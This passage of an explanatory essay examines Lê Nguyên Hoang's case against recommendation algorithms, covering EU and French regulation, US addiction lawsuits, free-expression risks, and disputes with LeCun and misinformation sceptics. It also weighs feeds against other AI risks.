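On 6 November, the European Commission issued a further preliminary finding, about the ranking itself. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, it objects that the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The finding is not a final decision, and Dittmer (2026) argues in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* that real reform needs binding design rules rather than quick fixes. Even a final decision would do only part of what Hoang wants, because the Commission could make TikTok interrupt a long run of videos about sadness, but Tournesol is concerned with what people should see instead.

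Hoang also points to Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques to materially distort people's behaviour. Most participants in the X experiment didn't notice the reordering, and he thinks this raises the question of whether the ban could cover feeds, though he agrees that the experiment isn't enough to justify banning recommendation AI. Such a case would be difficult to win, because the article also requires that the system impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm. Users can also see every post in a feed, even if they can't see why it is there. Hoang cites no case in which a regulator has used the article against a recommender.

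French legislators targeted recommendation in late January 2026, when they added an Article 1 bis to a draft law protecting minors on social media. Under the draft, as quoted by Hoang, "the provider may be held liable as a publisher" for information it highlights. Article 1 banned under-15s from social networks. Loupia (2026), in *Réseaux sociaux interdits aux moins de 15 ans*, reports that Parliament adopted the bill on 21 July, by 243 votes to 2 in the Senate and 279 to 81 in the National Assembly.

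The Constitutional Council struck down the ban on 14 August. According to Xinhua's *Le Conseil constitutionnel français censure l'interdiction des réseaux sociaux* (2026), the Council considered the ban a disproportionate restriction of free expression, partly because it treated all platforms alike, whatever their features, content or risks. The Senate had wanted to distinguish between platforms but gave this up in the July compromise (Mouly, *Réseaux sociaux : députés et sénateurs s’accordent sur une interdiction totale*, 2026). President Macron submitted a new version of the ban on 14 September, according to Carbonnet's *Interdiction des réseaux sociaux aux moins de 15 ans* (2026).

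What remained of the law was promulgated on 24 August, according to OpenCongress France's *Protéger les mineurs des risques auxquels les expose l’utilisation des réseaux sociaux*. Neither that page nor Xinhua's report mentions Article 1 bis, so it is unclear whether publisher liability survived. The ruling concerned access rather than ranking, although its reasoning favours rules aimed at particular features over blanket rules.

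In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury in the California case found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July.

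Section 230, a US law from 1996, shields platforms from liability for what other people post, so the woman's lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay. The verdict is therefore weaker evidence against recommendation AI than Hoang suggests in his account of the lawsuit, though it could still influence thousands of similar cases. Jury selection for a trial of Meta and Snap began in late October (CBS News, *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial over social media addiction*).

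### Free expression

A government that decides what feeds promote can make its critics' posts hard to find without deleting them. The critics might never find out, because platforms don't tell people when their posts aren't recommended. Even an honest government can pose this danger, because ministers who can order platforms to demote "harmful" videos can also influence what counts as harmful during an election campaign.

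The usual reply is that ranking is already an editorial choice, because people at the company set the feed's objective. Alombert adds that companies that avoid being classed as publishers should not impose an editorial line through their algorithms. The reply refutes the idea that feeds are neutral until the state interferes, but it doesn't show that the state would choose better. Platforms can also argue that if ranking is editorial, they should be as free to rank content as a newspaper is to choose its front page.

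Newspapers accept liability along with that freedom, and Article 1 bis would have treated platforms the same way. But a company liable for every video it promoted would have a strong incentive to recommend established broadcasters and avoid unknown people making serious accusations, even true ones.

Tournesol's private votes offer some protection, since contributors can support a video that criticises their government or employer without revealing it publicly, though a private vote counts only half as much as a public one. Alombert's plan offers more protection, because a government would have to take control of many recommenders instead of one, and she rejects state-owned networks that promote what the government approves of. However, her plan does the least for someone who freely chooses a harmful feed.

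## Reception and disputes: platform defenders, sceptics and AI researchers

Reviews of *La dictature des algorithmes* are hard to find, and most of the documented debate concerns its thesis rather than the book itself. David Chavalarias, a mathematician who directs the Institut des systèmes complexes in Paris, had already presented a similar thesis to French readers in *Toxic Data* (2022), which grew out of Politoscope, a project that analysed political activity on Twitter. Schuh reviewed the 2025 edition of *Toxic Data* in *Les réseaux sociaux, incompatibles avec la démocratie ?* and described as categorical its verdict that networks such as X and Facebook are dangerous for democracy.

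Hoang has also appeared twice on Le Futurologue, a French-language podcast. In one undated interview, the host asked why he concentrates on recommendation AI, whether it might be beneficial, and how it compares with a future "super AI". People who work on AI risk often ask the last question. Platform defenders and social scientists raise different objections.

### Whether platforms are wrongly blamed

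Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, defended Facebook while he was its chief AI scientist. He has since left the company, now called Meta, as Parlons Futur's *Départ de Yann LeCun, frustrations de la nouvelle équipe* recounts. In March 2021 the journalist Karen Hao published an investigation in *MIT Technology Review*, "How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation". Hao wrote that Mark Zuckerberg's desire for growth drove the company's decisions, and that its leaders had repeatedly weakened or halted efforts to clean up misinformation because those efforts would have slowed growth.

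LeCun answered Hao on Twitter, in posts that The Next Web (2021) collected. He accused her of factual errors and of wrongly assuming ill intent. He also argued that rising polarisation was "a uniquely American phenomenon" that began before Facebook existed, and that many countries where people use Facebook just as much had become less polarised over the previous decade. He blamed cable news and talk radio. He wrote this three years before the book and was not responding to Hoang.

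He was partly right about the trends. The economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro measured affective polarisation in twelve rich countries over four decades. It rose most in the United States, rose less in five other countries, including France and Switzerland, and fell in six. The rise therefore extends beyond the United States, but if Facebook were the main cause, one might expect it in all twelve countries.

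The comparison can't show that Facebook contributes nothing to hostility. If other changes in a country lower hostility by five points and feeds raise it by two, hostility falls by three even though the feeds are making it worse. But the same reasoning weakens Hoang's use of worldwide trends since 2012 as evidence against the platforms, because other changes could have affected those trends too.

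On Myanmar, LeCun conceded that Facebook hadn't acted quickly enough "to prevent some bad things from happening". He said the company had removed fake accounts that the government used to spread disinformation about the Rohingya, and had hired moderators who spoke Burmese. There were too many posts for them to read, he said, so Facebook built a Burmese-English translation system to let English-speaking moderators help, then software to detect hate speech in Burmese, and finally detectors that work in many languages without much training data.

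All of these measures are moderation. They could greatly reduce the amount of hate speech on Facebook, but they don't address Hoang's accusation that Facebook's recommendation system promoted it. If a detector catches nine hateful posts in ten, the ranking system can still show the tenth to a hundred people or a million. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who led Facebook's work on responsible AI, came closer to addressing the accusation when he told Hao that people would spread lies and hate speech on the platform whether or not it used AI. That is surely true, but it doesn't establish how many more people see the lies because of the ranking.

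The strongest evidence against LeCun's position came six months after his tweets, when the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing the Facebook Files. Hoang says these internal documents show recommendation AI pushing political discourse towards a systematically divisive tone. In one of them, Facebook employees reported that a Polish party's social media team had changed its posts from about half negative to 80% negative after Facebook altered its ranking in 2018. A party has an obvious motive to blame an algorithm for its own negative campaigning, and such accounts are limited evidence of a systematic effect. Still, this example comes from outside the United States and concerns ranking rather than moderation, so pointing to cable news or better hate-speech detectors doesn't answer it.

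### Whether the harm is unproven

Independent researchers can doubt the harm without wanting to defend platforms. Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at the CNRS in Paris, argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than most of us assume, that they tend to reject messages that clash with their beliefs, and that most attempts at mass persuasion fail. Sacha Altay, a psychologist who has worked with Mercier, published *Misinformation on Misinformation* in 2023 with Manon Berriche and Alberto Acerbi. They reject several popular beliefs, including that the internet is full of false news and that false news strongly affects what people do. Someone who shares a false story often agreed with it already, so counting shares or views doesn't measure persuasion.

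Acerbi, Altay and Mercier had drawn a practical conclusion in 2022 from a simulation. They gave a population a score that rises when people accept reliable news and falls when they accept false news. A simple version shows the logic. Suppose 95% of the news people see is reliable and they believe 60% of it, while 5% is false and they believe 30% of that:

$$0.95 \times 0.60 - 0.05 \times 0.30 = 0.555$$

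Because there is so little false news, the score would rise only to 0.57 if people stopped believing it altogether. Getting them to believe 61.6% of reliable news instead of 60% would raise the score just as much.

Oddly, this supports one of Hoang's main ideas. He has argued since 2020 that unseen good information may be a bigger problem than fake news, and a recommendation system is one way to get reliable news to more people. The simulation is less reassuring about places like Myanmar, because it counts every story equally, although a false rumour that sets off a massacre matters far more than an ordinary news item. An average can also hide a small group whose news is mostly false. Research on misinformation doesn't settle anything about compulsive use or harassment, which are also on Hoang's list.

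Hoang replied to the general complaint in his 2026 column without naming any sceptic. He compares technology companies to the "merchants of doubt" in industries such as tobacco, oil and PFAS (long-lasting industrial chemicals). Internal documents from those industries showed that manufacturers knew of harms before independent researchers did. Hoang says that digital companies have the further advantages of enormous influence over academic research and a monopoly on the incriminating data. He therefore thinks a scientist who says "it has not been proven" should add that the companies' deliberate opacity contributes to the lack of evidence. He considers it problematic, and perhaps irresponsible, to leave this out.

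The claim about secrecy is the best-supported part of this reply. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers had used to track how posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

As evidence of influence on academia, Hoang cites a 2021 paper by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, which compares how the tobacco and technology industries have used research funding. They found that more than half of the computer scientists whose funding they could trace at four leading North American universities had taken money from big technology companies. That is worrying, but most of the doubts come from psychologists and political scientists, not computer scientists, and Hoang doesn't trace any sceptic's funding. He also has interests of his own. The column promotes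 Tournesol, which he runs, and Le Futurologue introduces him as chief executive of Calicarpa, a company that sells training and advice on the security of machine learning. These interests don't make him wrong, but they do mean that the dispute can't be settled by looking at who pays whom.

The 2020 election studies on Facebook and Instagram show how hard it can be to judge a company's influence on research. Academics had the final say over the published papers, and Meta didn't pay them. But Meta's employees handled the raw data, and the outside academics could ask only for data they knew existed. Michael Wagner, a communication researcher who observed the project as its independent rapporteur, called the arrangement "independence by permission". He considered the research rigorous but didn't recommend it as a model. Sceptics who cite the studies' null results should mention these limits,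 which is roughly what Hoang asks.

Whether secrecy is itself evidence of harm is another matter. Hoang has written a book about Bayes' rule, which gives a way to work this out. The rule takes the odds someone gave a hypothesis $H$ before seeing some evidence $E$, and multiplies them by how much likelier that evidence is if the hypothesis is true:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}$$

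Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a feed does serious harm. A well-designed study would find nothing 95% of the time if the feed is harmless, and 20% of the time if it is harmful. If the study finds nothing, the chance of harm falls to 17%. Now suppose the company withholds so much data that studies miss real harm 80% of the time. Finding nothing then lowers the chance only to 46%, so it is very weak evidence that the feed is safe.

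Secrecy alone raises the estimated chance of harm much less. If a company with a harmful feed would hide its data 90% of the time, and one with a harmless feed 70% of the time, to protect trade secrets and users' privacy, then learning that a company hides its data raises the chance that its feed is harmful from 50% to 56%. Hoang is right that secrecy undermines findings of no harm. But he would need a reason to think that harmless companies are usually open before treating secrecy as strong evidence of guilt. Leaked documents are better evidence, because a company whose researchers had found no problem would be unlikely to have written them.

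Tobacco is also an awkward precedent, because Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950 by interviewing hospital patients, without needing anything from the manufacturers. PFAS fits Hoang's argument better, since the companies had evidence of toxicity decades before the public did. Feeds fall between the two, because outsiders can reorder a volunteer's feed with a browser extension, but only the platform can compare the effects of its ranking across all users.

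How much proof a society should demand depends on what it wants to do. If feeds turn out to be harmless, forcing companies to share data with researchers will have done fairly little harm, so weak evidence is enough to justify it. Prohibiting a service that billions of people use would require much stronger evidence. In the interview with Le Futurologue, Hoang discussed a "presumption of non-conformity", which in its ordinary sense would require companies to show that their systems comply with the law before being treated as compliant. Regulators treat new medicines this way. The presumption would be hard to apply to polarisation, because there is no agreed limit on how much of it a feed may cause.

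### Recommendation AI against other AI risks

In the blurb that booksellers print, Tallandier opens by calling recommendation AI "l'enjeu civilisationnel du siècle" (the civilisational issue of the century). The large claim in Hoang's 2026 column was therefore already part of the publisher's marketing in 2024. A reader can accept that feeds do harm without ranking them above every other issue.

The French state had other priorities when the book came out. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024) set out a national strategy. Its introduction acknowledges that AI tools are already ubiquitous, then presents generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, as a major turning point. Five days after the book's release, the commission's co-chairs, the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, presented its conclusions to a parliamentary office that assesses science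 and technology, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 188* (2024).

Several of the commission's fifteen members had ties to companies with a stake in the outcome. LeCun worked for Meta, Joëlle Barral for Google, and Arthur Mensch ran Mistral AI, a French developer of generative AI that Cédric O, a former digital minister, was advising. Other members included academics and a trade unionist. The members from Meta and Google may have preferred to discuss France's AI ambitions rather than the feeds of Facebook and YouTube, but the commission's mandate would explain that emphasis even if nobody had a conflict of interest. The government had set the group up in September 2023 as a committee on generative AI, in the excitement that followed ChatGPT.

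Advice to the French government differed. Alombert (2024), in *Assurer nos libertés à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle*, asked whether it was reasonable to control what citizens do online before trying to limit the power of platforms. She wanted the state to deal first with the platforms' technology and business models, which she saw as the source of both attention capture and disinformation.

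Generative AI and recommendation AI are also harder to separate than two lists of priorities suggest, because a convincing fake video does little political damage if hardly anyone sees it. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears of a flood of AI-generated misinformation were overblown, partly because there is already more false content than people want to consume. If they are right, making fakes easier to produce matters less than what directs people's attention to them. Simon and his colleagues stress people's own demand, whereas Hoang would stress the recommendation system, but on both views the fakes are the lesser problem.

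Hoang has long argued for putting recommendation algorithms first because they are already in use. In their 2020 public health paper, Hoang and colleagues complained that discussion focused on future uses such as drug discovery and personalised medicine, although billions of people were using recommendation algorithms every day. In 2026 he also compared revenues: OpenAI was forecasting about 12 billion dollars for 2025, against 201 billion for Meta (the English version of the column gives both figures in pounds). Revenue is a reasonable measure of how much attention a company can sell, but a poor measure of danger, since a small company can build a very dangerous system.

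The contrast between present and future uses has weakened since 2020. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots, so "already deployed" no longer applies only to recommendation AI.

Recommendation AI could still rank above other AI for harm done so far, since Facebook may have contributed to mass killing in Myanmar. The case for putting other AI first depends more on future systems. Software that plans and acts on its own could do far more damage as it becomes more capable, while there is no similar reason to expect feeds to become suddenly catastrophic. That seems a good reason to spend more of any new money and attention on autonomous software, though it doesn't make feeds any safer than they were in 2024.

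LeCun accepts neither ranking. In 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. According to Le Point, which had invited him to debate the historian Yuval Noah Harari, LeCun saw only an outcry from doomsayers. The people who rank advanced AI first are therefore mostly not platform defenders, and many of them could accept nearly everything Hoang says about feeds.

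Researchers who worry about advanced AI might accept that feeds matter for their own cause. Governments will have to make difficult decisions about advanced AI, and voters who see little except outrage are less likely to push for good ones. This applies Hoang's general argument that other problems depend on good information to AI itself. The argument is weaker if advanced AI arrives soon. Someone who expects AI to surpass humans in three years can't wait ten for better feeds to produce better-informed voters, and would do more good by working directly on AI laws or security. Improving recommendation now makes much more sense for someone who expects it to take twenty years.
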